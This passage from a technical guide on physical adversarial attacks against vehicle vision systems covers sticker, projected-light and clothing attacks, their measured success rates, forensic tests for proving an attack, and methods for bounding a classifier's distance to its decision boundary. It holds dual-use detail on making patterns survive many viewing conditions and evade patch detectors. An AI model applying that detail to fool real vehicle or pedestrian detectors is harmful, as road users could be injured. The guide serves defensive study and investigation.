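Here x is the image of the unaltered object, and t is a random transformation that imitates one set of viewing conditions. L is the loss, which is low when the classifier makes the error the attacker wants, and E is the average over all the transformations. Zimmer and colleagues averaged over viewing angle, distance, rotation, brightness, background, motion blur and small errors in aiming the light. Designers of printed patterns may also allow for the colours that printers reproduce badly.

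A change that works under all these conditions usually has to be larger than a digital one. Suppose the unaltered sign has a score of 1, and the classifier misreads it if the score falls below 0. An attacker who can edit the pixels directly needs a change with a strength of just over 1. Through a camera, only part of the effect may survive, for example 90% from close up, 50% at an angle and 20% from far away. The scores are then:

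| View | Strength 1 | Strength 2.5 | Strength 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close up | 0.10 | −1.25 | −3.95 |
| At an angle | 0.50 | −0.25 | −1.75 |
| Far away | 0.80 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| Average | 0.47 | −0.33 | −1.93 |

A change of strength 2.5 brings the average score below zero, but the classifier still reads the sign correctly from far away. The change has to be more than five times as strong as the digital one to work in all three views. A low average loss therefore doesn't guarantee that an attack works in every view.

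Fine detail is also of little use because a distant camera blurs it. Physical patterns therefore tend to consist of large blocks or patches, which people can often see. To avoid notice, attackers can use light that only the camera records or make the pattern look ordinary. *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier attacks that imitated rust, snow, shadows and graffiti.

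### Hard cases

The three conditions classify most incidents easily, but a few are harder:

| Event | Acts through the sensor | Intended to cause the error | Depends on the design | Physical adversarial example? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car brakes for a stop sign pictured on a billboard | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A classifier misreads a worn or graffitied sign | Yes | Usually not | Sometimes | Usually not |
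| Someone projects a designed pattern onto a sign | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Someone dazzles the camera with a bright lamp | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Electromagnetic interference adds a designed pattern to the picture | Partly | Yes | Yes | Borderline |
| Someone feeds a video to face recognition in place of the camera's picture | No | Yes | No | No |

*ROCAS* (Feng, Ye et al., 2024) describes a real case in which a Tesla on Autopilot made an emergency stop because it recognised a stop sign in a roadside billboard advertisement. The advertiser meant no harm, so the event was an ordinary failure.

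If someone had put up the billboard to make cars brake, whether it was an adversarial example would depend on how people saw it. A picture of a stop sign that people recognise as part of an advertisement could be one, because only the car responds to it as an instruction. A convincing forgery of a stop sign is not an adversarial example, because a person would also mistake it for a real sign.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply a similar test in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. They generated images that look like logos or graffiti to people but that a car's recognition system classifies as traffic signs. In their user study, 68% of participants mistook images from an earlier method for ordinary traffic signs, which the researchers counted as a failure of that method.

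Wear on a sign is unintentional, and people who paint graffiti on signs usually have human viewers in mind. But some attacks imitate dirt and graffiti, so a responder can't identify an attack by appearance alone. The responder needs evidence of how the marking got there and whether its design caused the error.

Projected light counts as physical even though it disappears when the projector is turned off. Dazzling the camera is different because the shape of the light doesn't matter. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, puts jamming and spoofing in a separate category of sensor attacks.

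Electromagnetic interference is harder to classify. An attacker may be able to use it to alter the picture inside the camera, which satisfies the second and third conditions. But nothing in the scene changes, and a witness beside the car would notice nothing unusual. Treating this as a sensor attack is more useful, because any evidence will be in the camera's electronics or recordings and not at the roadside.

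The last row describes a tax fraud in China, which MITRE's ATLAS catalogue also records. Two people got into a local government's tax system, which used face recognition to check its users, and issued invoices from a shell company. They turned photographs of real people into videos and fed these to the software in place of the camera's picture. The scheme began in 2018 and brought in $77 million.

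The fraud fails the first condition because it bypassed the camera. It also fails the third, because the software matched the faces correctly but wrongly accepted that a live person was present. Li and colleagues likewise class intercepting camera data as a digital attack. A responder who looked for suspicious glasses or make-up would have found nothing, but the device that sent the video might have held the evidence.

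### Tests on production cars

Most research on road signs uses classifiers that the researchers trained themselves. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), which appeared at the NDSS security conference in 2025, instead reports tests of 30 attack combinations on four production cars. Twenty-eight had no effect. The other two, both against one car's recognition of stop signs, worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%.

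One likely reason for the low rate is that three of the four cars, once they had recognised a sign, remembered it until they had passed it. Suppose a car captures 60 frames of a sign as it approaches, and an attack has a 95% chance of hiding the sign in each frame. If one correct reading is enough for the car to remember the sign, the attack has to succeed in all 60 frames. If the frames were independent, the probability of that would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%.

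Memory has the opposite effect when the attacker wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there. If a pattern looks like a stop sign in only 5% of frames, the probability that the car detects a stop sign at least once in 60 frames is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. These figures exaggerate the effect because successive frames are similar, so errors tend to occur together. A car may also require several matching readings before it accepts a sign, which would protect it from false signs but make real ones easier to hide.

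This difference may help to explain why Ma and colleagues succeeded much more often. Their patterns, which create false signs, fooled the sign recognition of two commercial cars 97% of the time, across two types of sign and several positions. They also designed their patterns to transfer to unfamiliar models, which patterns from older attacks often fail to do. Their result shows that 6.67% is a poor estimate of the risk from newer attacks. Because the two studies used different attacks, we can't tell from these results whether production cars became easier to fool between the studies.

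### Recent attacks on research models

Zimmer and colleagues tested near-infrared patterns with cameras that had no infrared filter, because a filter would block the light. They argue that the cameras in many modern cars also lack this filter. They mounted a camera in a car, drove past altered signs and ran their own models on the video. They tested five kinds of attack, including making one speed limit look like another and hiding the sign completely. The attacks succeeded in 80% to 99% of frames at 10 km/h and in 84% to 98% at 30 km/h.

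Those results apply to fairly dim conditions. The stationary outdoor tests took place at about 1,000 lux, while full daylight is usually above 10,000 lux. In simulations of one attack, the success rate fell from 92% at 2,000 lux to 41% at 4,000 lux. The researchers reported their findings to several manufacturers but did not test the attack on a production car's own recognition system.

Ji and colleagues studied a less conspicuous kind of printed pattern, confined to a narrow band around the edge of a sign. It covers less than 10% of the image on average and leaves the number or symbol uncovered. They printed altered signs on A4 paper, photographed them with a phone from 0.5 to 1.5 metres away, and gave the cropped photographs to four classifiers. The attack succeeded 78.3% of the time on the model it was designed for and 43.3% to 51.7% of the time on the other three.

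These figures are probably too high for a real road. The team printed the examples that had transferred best in digital tests, and success fell with distance. A sheet of A4 paper is 21 centimetres wide, so at 1.5 metres it looks about as wide as a 60-centimetre sign does at 4.3 metres. By the time a car is that close, it has normally had many chances to read the sign, and at 50 km/h it reaches the sign about a third of a second later.

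Huang and colleagues tested their patterned clothes with cameras mounted 3 metres high indoors and 5 metres high outdoors, to imitate roadside surveillance. The detector, YOLO-v5, counted a person as present if its confidence was above 50%. It missed the wearer in 392 of 525 images, or about 75%, and its average confidence fell from 84% to 39%. In a comparison of postures, YOLO-v5 always detected people in ordinary clothes. It detected people in the patterned clothes 9% of the time when they stood still and 36% of the time when they walked. Walking folds the cloth, hides parts of the pattern and exposes more of the body. The walking figure matters more for a pedestrian detector.

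The pattern's effect also depended on the detector. In separate digital tests, the researchers designed a pattern for YOLO-v2 and tried it on newer detectors. YOLO-v8n detected 64% of the people wearing it, while YOLO-v12n detected 92%. A responder therefore can't assume an object that fools one detector will fool the next version.

### From a misread frame to a changed action

A success rate can refer to single frames, to the system's final output, or to the vehicle's behaviour. The rates for near-infrared light and edge patches are per frame or photograph. The NDSS study measured whether the car's recognition system as a whole made the error. In Tencent's test, the car itself moved into the wrong lane.

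Other components usually sit between the frame and the action, and they can correct an error or pass it on. A tracker, for example, links detections over time so that a person doesn't vanish from the record after one missed frame. Huang and colleagues' pattern succeeded 89% of the time against ByteTrack, which relies on the detector in every frame, and 29% of the time against QDTrack, which makes more use of earlier frames. SiamRPN++, which follows a person's image without using the detector, failed 6% of the time with the pattern and 5% with ordinary clothes.

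The length of each failure matters as well as the number of missed frames. In simulated video, the longest run of consecutive frames in which YOLO-v2 missed the wearer was typically about 11, or less than half a second at 25 frames a second. A system that keeps a person's track for a full second after the last detection could bridge such a gap, but the longest gap was about 29 frames, slightly more than a second.

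In other cases, a weak signal leads to a drastic action. Feng and colleagues analysed a simulated incident in which a self-driving program stopped in the middle of a roundabout because of a red truck ahead. The program estimated a probability of only about 20% that it needed to brake, but its threshold for an emergency stop was 10%. An attacker might not need a confident misclassification to make such a system stop.

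Other information, such as a map, can also limit the damage, but it doesn't always make the car safe. If the map gives a limit of 80 km/h and the camera reads 20, Zimmer and colleagues expect that the car would probably brake, which may be what the attacker wants. Ma and colleagues tested for unnecessary braking on PASS, a platform that simulates a complete driving system. Their false signs caused unnecessary emergency stops every time, while the older attacks they tried caused none. This is stronger evidence of danger than a misread frame, but it comes from a simulation, not the two commercial cars.

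There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone maliciously using a physical adversarial example against a vehicle or a pedestrian detector. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because projected light leaves no trace, someone may peel off a sticker before an investigator arrives, and a car that misses a sign may record nothing unusual. But cruder methods, such as stealing a stop sign, are easier here too because they require no knowledge of machine learning.

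## Establishing that an object or scene was an attack

Without a query log or a clean original, the responder may still have the object itself, a video of the approach and readings from a second sensor such as radar. They can also return to the object, photograph it in new conditions and alter it. A clean copy of a road sign is easy to obtain because sign designs are standard. Clothes and projected light are harder to examine afterwards.

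### Locating a patch

One way to look for an adversarial patch is to test whether part of a picture forces the same answer wherever it appears. Jujutsu, a detector from 2023, does this in three steps:

1. Find the region that most influences the model's answer.
2. Paste that region into pictures of other things.
3. Flag the region if the model gives those pictures the same label as the original.

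In *PhySense*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) tested Jujutsu on simulated patches attached to vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, and it missed 79.8% of the attacks. Jujutsu was designed for patches that work on any object, whereas a patch made for the back of a car may have a different effect when placed on a pedestrian. It also located patches poorly, with the overlap between the marked region and the real patch averaging only 51% of the total area they covered.

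A responder can do the pasting test by hand, but a patch that fails it may still be adversarial, and an ordinary picture can pass it. For instance, a photograph of a stop sign should make a detector report a stop sign wherever someone pastes it.

Other detectors learn what patches look like, so an attacker can try to change the patch's appearance. Huang and colleagues smoothed the joins between the repeated tiles of their clothing pattern, because sharp edges can reveal a pattern. They report that the clothing pattern resisted the patch detector NAPGuard. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) similarly reports that several defences failed against one outfit.

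These detectors are difficult to test because few collections of patches exist, as *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) points out. *DisPatch* (2025) used APRICOT, a collection of 873 test photographs of real patches designed to make a victim model detect an object that isn't there. Every photograph contains a patch, so the collection can't show how often these detectors flag innocent stickers or posters. An attack also counts as successful if the victim model reports, with a confidence above 0.3, any false object that overlaps the patch even slightly, and a car might ignore such a detection.

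### Consistency across frames

In video, an object's movement may not match its label. PercepGuard, another detector from 2023, tracks the box that the vision system draws around each object and predicts the object's class from how the box's size and position change. If the system labels a pedestrian as a car, the box will still be tall and narrow and move at walking pace.

In Yu's tests, PercepGuard detected 95.9% of attacks but had a false positive rate of 23.3%, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of only about 4. This was partly because physical attacks often fail in some frames. The object then seemed to jump from place to place, and PercepGuard mistook some cyclists for faster vehicles.

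A simpler defence is to act only when several successive frames give the same result, but an attack can last long enough to defeat it. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) tested patches on three driving systems built on vision-language models, which process both images and text. The errors typically lasted six to eight frames, so they would have passed a rule requiring three to five matching frames. Huang's team designed its pattern to cause long unbroken runs of missed frames.

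A responder can examine footage of the camera's whole approach to the sign instead of five frames. If the error moves across the picture with the sign, that points to the sign. An error that stays in the same part of the picture points to dirt on the lens. If the system misreads everything in view, the camera or the software is a more likely cause.

### Reasoning from physical properties

A patch may change a detector's label for a car, but the car remains the same size and keeps moving like a car. PhySense, the detector that Yu's team designed, uses such properties in four steps:

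1. Estimate each object's size, position and movement in three dimensions from the video.
2. Describe the object by its size, surface texture, behaviour and interactions with other objects.
3. Find the labels that best fit all the objects together, taking account of earlier frames.
4. Raise an alarm if a label differs from the one the vision system gave.

If a patch on the back of a car makes the vision system label the car as a pedestrian, PhySense should reject the label because the object is 1.8 metres wide and is travelling at 50 km/h in a traffic lane. Size was the most useful of the four properties. Without it, PhySense recovered the correct label in 70.2% of attacks instead of 98.3%.

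The team tested PhySense against two sizes of patch on three collections of driving video, one of them simulated. It detected at least 99.6% of attacks in every test, with false positive rates between 0% and 5.2%, so the likelihood ratio of an alarm was about 19 in the worst case. The team also used the cameras of a Tesla Model 3 to film vehicles carrying printed, displayed or projected patterns, and PhySense did only slightly worse on these recordings. The team ran its own vision system on them, so this was not a test of Tesla's software. Displayed and projected patterns often failed in daylight, so the team tested those in the dark.

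Attackers who knew about PhySense had limited success. When they targeted its texture and behaviour analysis, 12% of their examples got past it at least once, compared with 7% when they used its final output as feedback. An attack meant to exploit its memory of earlier frames never worked. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with more computing time could do better.

PhySense is less useful for deciding whether an error was an attack, because it detects wrong labels whatever their cause. The tests excluded objects that the vision system misclassified without a patch, so the likelihood ratio of 19 compares attacked objects with correctly labelled ones. A responder who already knows that the label was wrong therefore learns little from an alarm. The tests also covered only vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, and size and movement can't distinguish a 30 speed-limit sign from an 80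 one.

### Comparing sensors

Lidar measures distances with laser pulses, and radar with radio waves. Neither relies on printed colours, so they can expose some attacks on cameras. If a patterned shirt hides a pedestrian from the camera's detector, lidar should still record something the size of a person. If a picture makes the detector report a car, lidar should record a flat surface. Lidar is little help if a sticker changes the number on a sign.

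Sensors also disagree when there is no attack. When Yu's team used lidar to build PhySense's three-dimensional model, accuracy fell to 85.6% because the lidar software missed some objects that no one had tampered with. Agreement between sensors doesn't rule out an attack either. Yu and colleagues cite a 2021 attack that targeted cameras and lidar together by altering the shape of traffic cones.

Defenders can also check several cameras against each other. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) trained a detector on pairs of successive images from three cameras with overlapping views. The detector made no errors on 4,450 simulated test samples, which were either normal or affected by one of three attacks: blur caused by sound waves, stripes caused by electromagnetic interference, and digital changes that create ghost objects. But it had seen all three attacks in training, and the attackers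 didn't know about the detector.

None of these attacks altered an object in the scene. A sticker looks much the same to every camera and stays in place from one frame to the next, so a consistency check like this would probably miss it. Comparing cameras can still help locate the cause. If one camera recorded a disturbance and another with the same view did not, the responder should examine the first camera before the roadside.

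### Replaying an accident with one thing changed

In counterfactual replay, an investigator reconstructs an accident, changes one element and reruns the system to see whether the accident still happens. ROCAS, the tool that Feng and colleagues developed for self-driving cars, works in four steps:

1. Rebuild the accident in a simulator from the recorded positions of the car and everything around it.
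2. Change the surroundings but not the software, and look for the smallest change that prevents the accident. This identifies the object that triggered it.
3. Compare the messages between the software's components in the two runs, to find the component that first behaved differently.
4. Restore the surroundings and look for the smallest change to that component's settings that prevents the accident.

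One car stopped in a roundabout behind a red truck that partly resembled a red traffic light. Deleting the truck prevented the stop, as did raising the threshold for emergency braking, but raising the speed limit did not.

Feng and colleagues tested ROCAS on 144 simulated accidents of 12 types, involving two open-source driving programs. It identified the triggering object for every type and a setting responsible for the accident in ten. The other two types happened because the program lacked a feature, such as a way to avoid being hit from the side. The third step was essential for speed because one program had 1,114 settings, and a search through all of them found nothing in 12 hours.

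Choi, Cheng and Zhang had earlier built RVPLAYER (2022), which lets an investigator switch parts of the recorded information on or off during a replay. They tested it on six robotic vehicles, two of them virtual, and on five recordings of real automated driving. It found the root causes of 1,194 attacks of various kinds without a false positive, and its selective logging had 6.57% of the overhead of a simple design. Feng and colleagues argue that RVPLAYER suits drones, which mostly react to disturbances such as wind, but is hard to apply to self-driving cars, which also have to anticipate what other road users will do.

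*ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) analyses recordings of accidents without rerunning the system. It first discards the parts of a recording that are unrelated to the accident, then checks whether the car correctly predicted the movements of others, made a reasonable decision, planned a safe speed and followed the plan. It found causes in 103 of 110 simulated accidents (93.64%). In another 1,206 accidents, where the team had deliberately put a fault in the software, it correctly identified the cause for 96.44% of prediction faults and 85.73% of planning faults. The team did not test faults in perception, the part of the system that an adversarial sticker affects.

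*Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (Wan, Huai and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that can test perception directly. It replaces one component's output with the correct output from the simulator and reruns the scene. Their example is the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car. The software detected the woman 5.2 seconds before the collision but classified her first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object. Each change of label erased the record of her movement, so the software failed to predict her path. If correct labels would have prevented the collision, the error began in perception. In tests, the tool identified the responsible component every time and the exact message more than 98% of the time.

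These methods can show that a car stopped because of a particular object, but they can't show that anyone intended the stop. The red truck, for example, was not an attack. A reconstruction based on positions also leaves out any sticker, unless someone photographs it and adds it to the simulation.

To test whether a sticker on a road sign caused an error, the responder can paint the sign's standard design over the sticker in every frame of the recorded video and rerun the vision system. If the system now recognises the sign, the sticker probably caused the error, either through its design or by covering part of the sign. This test doesn't show what the car would have done next, because braking would have changed the later frames.

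### Effects on small vehicles

A vehicle's own logs may help distinguish an altered scene from an intrusion into its software. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, March 2026) compared five kinds of attack on a small robot vehicle that followed a track using one camera. The team did ten runs for each version of an attack, and each run had five seconds of normal driving and eight seconds of attack. The table gives one version of each kind. In normal driving, the average steering deviation was 0.018.

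| Attack | Steering deviation | Processing time | Frame rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 0.27 | +24% | −21% |
| PGD | 0.42 | +3,360% | −69% |
| Altered steering commands | 0.72 | +2% | No clear change |
| Dropped frames | 0.08 | +25% | −75% |
| Lane lines projected onto the floor | 0.27 | −7% | +4% |

The averages clearly differ, but some of the differences come from how the team ran the attacks. Projected lane lines and the fast gradient sign method had the same effect on steering and differed only in timing. The gradient attack slowed the vehicle because it ran on the vehicle's own computer. An attacker who prepared a pattern elsewhere and printed it would not add this computing load.

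The projected lines were the only physical attack, and their signature was a large steering error with nearly normal timing. An innocent mark on the floor that the model mistook for a lane line should produce the same signature. The experiment included normal driving but no ordinary misreadings, so it can't show how to tell the two apart. The team did not build or test a detector based on differences in steering error and timing.

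Nguyen and colleagues caution that the results may not transfer to larger vehicles with several sensors and more powerful computers. Their vehicle moved at only 1 to 2 metres a second and only had to follow a track. The exact figures are therefore unlikely to apply to a production car, but some of the reasoning should. A sticker is unlikely to cause a 35-fold increase in processing time, so a responder who sees such an increase should look for an intrusion or a software fault. If timing is normal, they can compare the model's recorded output with the command that reached the wheels. A difference would mean that something changed the command after the model produced it.

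### Investigating a sticker on a sign

Suppose a car drives past a stop sign without recognising it, and the responder finds a colourful sticker on the sign. They first save the car's recordings and software version, then photograph and measure the sticker in place. With permission, they move the sign to a closed road and test it with the same type of camera and the same software:

| Test | If the error still happens | If the error stops |
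|---|---|---|
| Photograph the sign again in similar conditions | Favours a lasting cause in the sign or the software | Favours a passing cause, such as glare, a dirty lens or projected light |
| Remove the sticker | Favours a damaged sign or a weakness in the model | Favours the sticker, through its design or by covering the sign |
| Add a plain sticker of the same size in the same position | Favours covering as the cause | Favours the sticker's design |
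| Vary the angle, distance and light | Favours a pattern made to work in many views, or a general weakness in the model | Favours a chance combination of conditions, or a weak attack |
| Try other models | Favours a sign that is hard to read, or an attack that transfers | Favours an attack on one model, or a fault peculiar to it |

The plain sticker is the most important control. Ji and colleagues note that patches designed for the greatest effect often cover the main content of a sign, where any sticker might cause an error. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes such a test with a pedestrian holding a sheet of paper. From a slowly approaching car, a detector recognised the person with a confidence above 0.9 when the sheet was blank, but missed them completely when it carried the adversarial pattern. A responder should also try stickers in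 the same colours with the pattern scrambled, in case the colours alone cause the error.

Suppose the car drives towards the sign ten times with each sticker, and misses the sign nine times with the suspect sticker and once with the plain one. If the design made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance in only about one in 1,800 such experiments. The responder should count approaches, not frames, because the frames from one approach are not independent tests.

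The distance between the camera and the object matters too. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a test car approached a printed adversarial stop sign from 50 metres away. The sign fooled the car's object detector at 25 and 20 metres. A responder who took one photograph from close up might have missed the error.

In the same experiment, a second model, which marks the outline of each object, still found the sign at both distances because the attack targeted only the object detector. Such a disagreement favours an attack on one model over a sign that is hard to read. But two models can also disagree about an innocent image, so the responder should check how often they disagree about ordinary signs with ordinary stickers.

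Even if every test indicates that a sticker's design caused the error, the sticker may not have been intended as an attack. Suppose a company's cars pass 10,000 signs with ordinary stickers, and one sticker in 500 causes an error that a plain sticker would not. That gives 20 ordinary stickers whose design caused an error. If the cars also encounter five real attacks, only five of the 25 stickers, or 20%, are adversarial. The rarity of such stickers is not evidence of intent, because the responder started with one that had already caused an error.

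Better evidence of intent would be the same pattern on several signs, or a close match to a published adversarial pattern. It would also help to show that the sticker causes errors over a much wider range of views than any of the ordinary stickers do.

A responder cannot tell from a pattern alone who put it there, even if it was clearly designed to fool a classifier. The designer may have published it for others to print, and the person who stuck it on a sign may have thought it was a decoration. Researchers may also have left it behind after a test. To identify who placed it, the responder needs other evidence, such as fingerprints, printing records or video from a nearby camera.

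### What witnesses notice

People who saw the event may not have noticed anything suspicious. Zhang, Chen and Xiong surveyed 100 car owners in the United States for *Human Drivers’ Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks* (2023). In still pictures, participants rated altered stop signs and roads as less clear than normal ones. Each participant then watched one of two short simulated videos of an attack, without being told that it showed an attack.

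In one video, a car failed to recognise an altered stop sign and overshot it. Only 3 of the 57 viewers mentioned that the sign was malicious, and 54 said that the car had stopped at the sign. In the other video, a dirty-looking patch on the road made a car swerve into an oncoming truck. Of the 43 viewers, 28 blamed an AI error and 24 mentioned the condition of the road. Several thought the patch was ice. On average, neither group believed that an attack had caused what they saw.

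A witness's failure to notice anything odd is therefore almost no evidence against an attack. Suppose 5% of witnesses to an attack on a sign would mention an attack, as in the survey, and none would mention one if there had been no attack. Then a witness who doesn't mention one lowers the odds of an attack by only about 5%. A witness who does mention one should count for more, but it's unclear how much more. The survey included no video of an ordinary failure, so it didn't measure how often people suspect an attack when there wasn't one.

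The setting may have made the attacks harder to notice. Participants watched an 11-second video online, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the size and angle of the stop sign may have hidden the alteration. A driver at the scene might see more but would have less time to study the sign.

Witnesses may have seen something useful without recognising its importance. A responder should ask what was on the sign or the road before asking whether it was an attack. For example, if a witness remembers a patch of ice on a warm, dry day, the responder should find out what the patch was.

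## Measuring the distance from an input to the boundary

After confirming an attack, a responder needs to know how small a change is enough to fool the classifier and, later, whether a repair has made a larger change necessary. Both questions are about boundary distance, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, define as

Δ(x) = min ‖r‖ such that k(x + r) ≠ k(x)

Here k(x) is the label of the input x, r is the change, and ‖r‖ is its size, usually measured in the ℓ2 norm. The altered input must also be valid, so no pixel can be darker than black or brighter than white.

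The responder can measure the distance to the boundary from the unaltered original or from the suspicious input. Measuring from the original gives the smallest change the attacker needed to reach the boundary. The distance from the suspicious input shows how deep it lies in the wrong region. Suppose the original is 0.3 from the boundary and the attacker makes a change of 1.0 in the most direct direction. The suspicious input could be as much as 0.7 from the boundary. A responder who has only the suspicious input can't use its distance to work out how far the original was from the boundary.

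### Upper and lower bounds

Computing the boundary distance exactly is rarely possible for a large network. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, explain why for a common type of network that is linear within each of many small regions. Finding the smallest change within one region is easy, but there are too many regions to check. A network with 100 units that can each be on or off has up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, and real networks have far more units. The general problem is NP-hard, which means no one knows an efficient method that works in every case.

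The responder can therefore only put bounds on the distance. Any successful attack gives an upper bound, because if a change of size 0.5 alters the label, the smallest such change can't be larger than 0.5. A lower bound requires a proof that no change up to a given size alters the label. If the responder has an attack at 0.5 and a proof up to 0.2, the true distance lies between 0.2 and 0.5. A failed attack gives no bound, since a better attack might succeed.

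An attack gives only an upper bound on the distance to the boundary, which matters most when checking a repair. Suppose the best attack needed a change of 0.5 before the repair and needs 0.9 afterwards. The boundary may have moved away, or the repair may have made the attack worse at finding it. A proof that no change up to 0.6 alters the label would show that the boundary moved away, because the distance was at most 0.5 before the repair.

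Upper bounds from well-known attacks can be much too high. Croce and his co-authors built an attack that finds the smallest adversarial change exactly within each of a few hundred of the network's linear regions, which it chooses by searching near the best adversarial example found so far. It worked on networks with more than 2.8 million units and usually did at least as well as the best of three established attacks. On networks trained to resist attacks, the established attacks sometimes greatly overestimated the ℓ2 distance. A responder should run several attacks and keep the smallest successful change.

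### Score gaps and local linear steps

The distance from an input to the boundary depends on the gap between the top two scores and on how quickly that gap can shrink as the input changes. For a linear model, *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) gives the ℓ2 distance as the gap divided by the size of the weights, which is the fastest rate at which the gap can shrink. A gap of 2 means a distance of 0.2 if the gap can shrink by 10 per unit of change in the input, but a distance of 4 if it can shrink by only 0.5. The gap alone doesn't measure distance, because multiplying all of a model's scores by ten makes every gap ten times as large without moving the boundary.

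The class with the second-highest score may not be the nearest one. Suppose the score gap to the second class is 1 and shrinks by at most 2 per unit of distance, while the gap to the third class is 3 and shrinks by at most 10. The distances are 0.5 and 0.3, so the third class is closer.

DeepFool applies this calculation repeatedly to models that aren't linear:

1. At the current point, replace each class's score with a linear function that has the same value and slope.
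2. For every other class, divide the score gap by the rate at which it shrinks.
3. Move the input to the nearest of these approximate boundaries.
4. Repeat from the new point until the label changes.

DeepFool can overestimate the distance even for a model with one input number. Suppose the score is g(x) = 4 − x², with the boundary at x = 2, and DeepFool starts from x = 1. The score there is 3 and its slope is −2, so DeepFool moves by 3/2 = 1.5 to x = 2.5. The label has changed, so it stops and reports a distance of 1.5. The true distance is 1, so the result is still a valid upper bound.

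A binary search between the start and end points can tighten the estimate. In this example, the search would find the boundary at x = 2 and give the right distance, but for an image it would find only where the boundary crosses that line. The responder can also search along the line from the original input to the suspicious one. This needs only the classifier's labels and shows how much of the attacker's change was necessary.

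Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested DeepFool on GoogLeNet, a network that classifies photographs. The changes it found averaged 0.19% of the image's ℓ2 size, compared with 4.7% for the fast gradient sign method. The older method therefore overestimated the distance to the boundary by a factor of about 25, and possibly more, because DeepFool isn't guaranteed to find the smallest change either. Burfitt and colleagues found that the fast gradient sign method was much less effective at points far from the training data, where the slopes almost vanish. An unusual input may therefore look far from the boundary only because the method had almost no slope to follow.

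Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, used DeepFool to measure how far images were from the boundary during training. The average distance rose after the first pass through the training data and then fell, even while accuracy was still improving. A retrained model can therefore be more accurate but easier to attack, so the responder should measure the exact version that was in service. Misclassified images were also much closer to the boundary on average than correctly classified ones, which is another reason not to treat a small distance as a sign of attack.

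### Estimating a lower bound by sampling

The score gap can give a lower bound on the distance to the boundary if the responder knows the steepest slope anywhere nearby. If the gap is 2 and can't shrink by more than 8 per unit of change in the input, an attacker needs a change of at least 2/8 = 0.25. The steepest slope is hard to find because a network may be much steeper at some point that no one has checked.

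In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proposed a method called CLEVER for estimating the steepest slope around an input. They took 500 batches of 1,024 random points around the input and recorded the steepest slope in each batch. They then fitted a distribution used for extreme values, such as record floods, and used its upper limit as their estimate. The method does not require running an attack, and the researchers applied it to large networks that classify photographs.

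A true lower bound can never exceed the size of a successful attack, but CLEVER's estimates sometimes did, so they are not guaranteed lower bounds. On Inception-v3, the estimate exceeded the ℓ2 change found by the Carlini–Wagner attack for 15% to 25% of images, depending on which wrong class the attack targeted. On two other networks, this happened for at most 4% of images. Weng's team points out that the differences on Inception-v3 were fairly small.

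Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample adds a step that rounds every pixel to one of a fixed set of values. The model's score is then flat almost everywhere and changes only in jumps. Random points nearly always land on the flat parts, so CLEVER measures slopes of zero and rates the model as very robust, although rounding has hardly changed how easy the model is to fool. This is a case of gradient masking, in which a model's slopes become useless for finding adversarial examples that still exist. Goodfellow adds that a computer's ordinary numerical rounding can have the same effect without any warning to the user.

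Weng's team replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) that CLEVER is meant for people who know how their model processes its inputs and can therefore calculate the slopes as if the rounding step weren't there. In a test on 100 photographs with randomly chosen target classes, the average estimate was 0.36 without rounding and 0.26 with it, so rounding no longer made the model look more robust. This answers the counterexample for a defender who knows about the rounding, but the general objection remains because the samples may still miss the steepest slope. A responder can use CLEVER to decide where to look more closely, but should not report its result as a lower bound.

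### Formal verification

A verification tool tries to prove that no change up to a given size alters the label. Most tools calculate a range of possible values for each unit in the network, layer by layer, and check whether the range for the final score stays on one side of the boundary.

Suppose a model has one input, x, and two units with values 3x and 2x, and its score is 3x − 2x − 0.5. The input is x = 1, and the tool has to check all changes up to 0.2, so x runs from 0.8 to 1.2. The first unit then lies between 2.4 and 3.6, and the second between 1.6 and 2.4. Taking the worst of each range gives a score of 2.4 − 2.4 − 0.5 = −0.5, so the tool can't rule out a change of label. But the label never changes within this range, because the two units can't reach their worst values at the same x.

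The tool can fix this by splitting the range and checking each part separately:

| Range of x | Lowest first unit | Highest second unit | Score is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 1.0 to 1.2 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.1 |

Every part is above zero, which proves that the boundary is more than 0.2 away. Splitting works well here, but the number of parts can grow enormously in a network with thousands of inputs and units.

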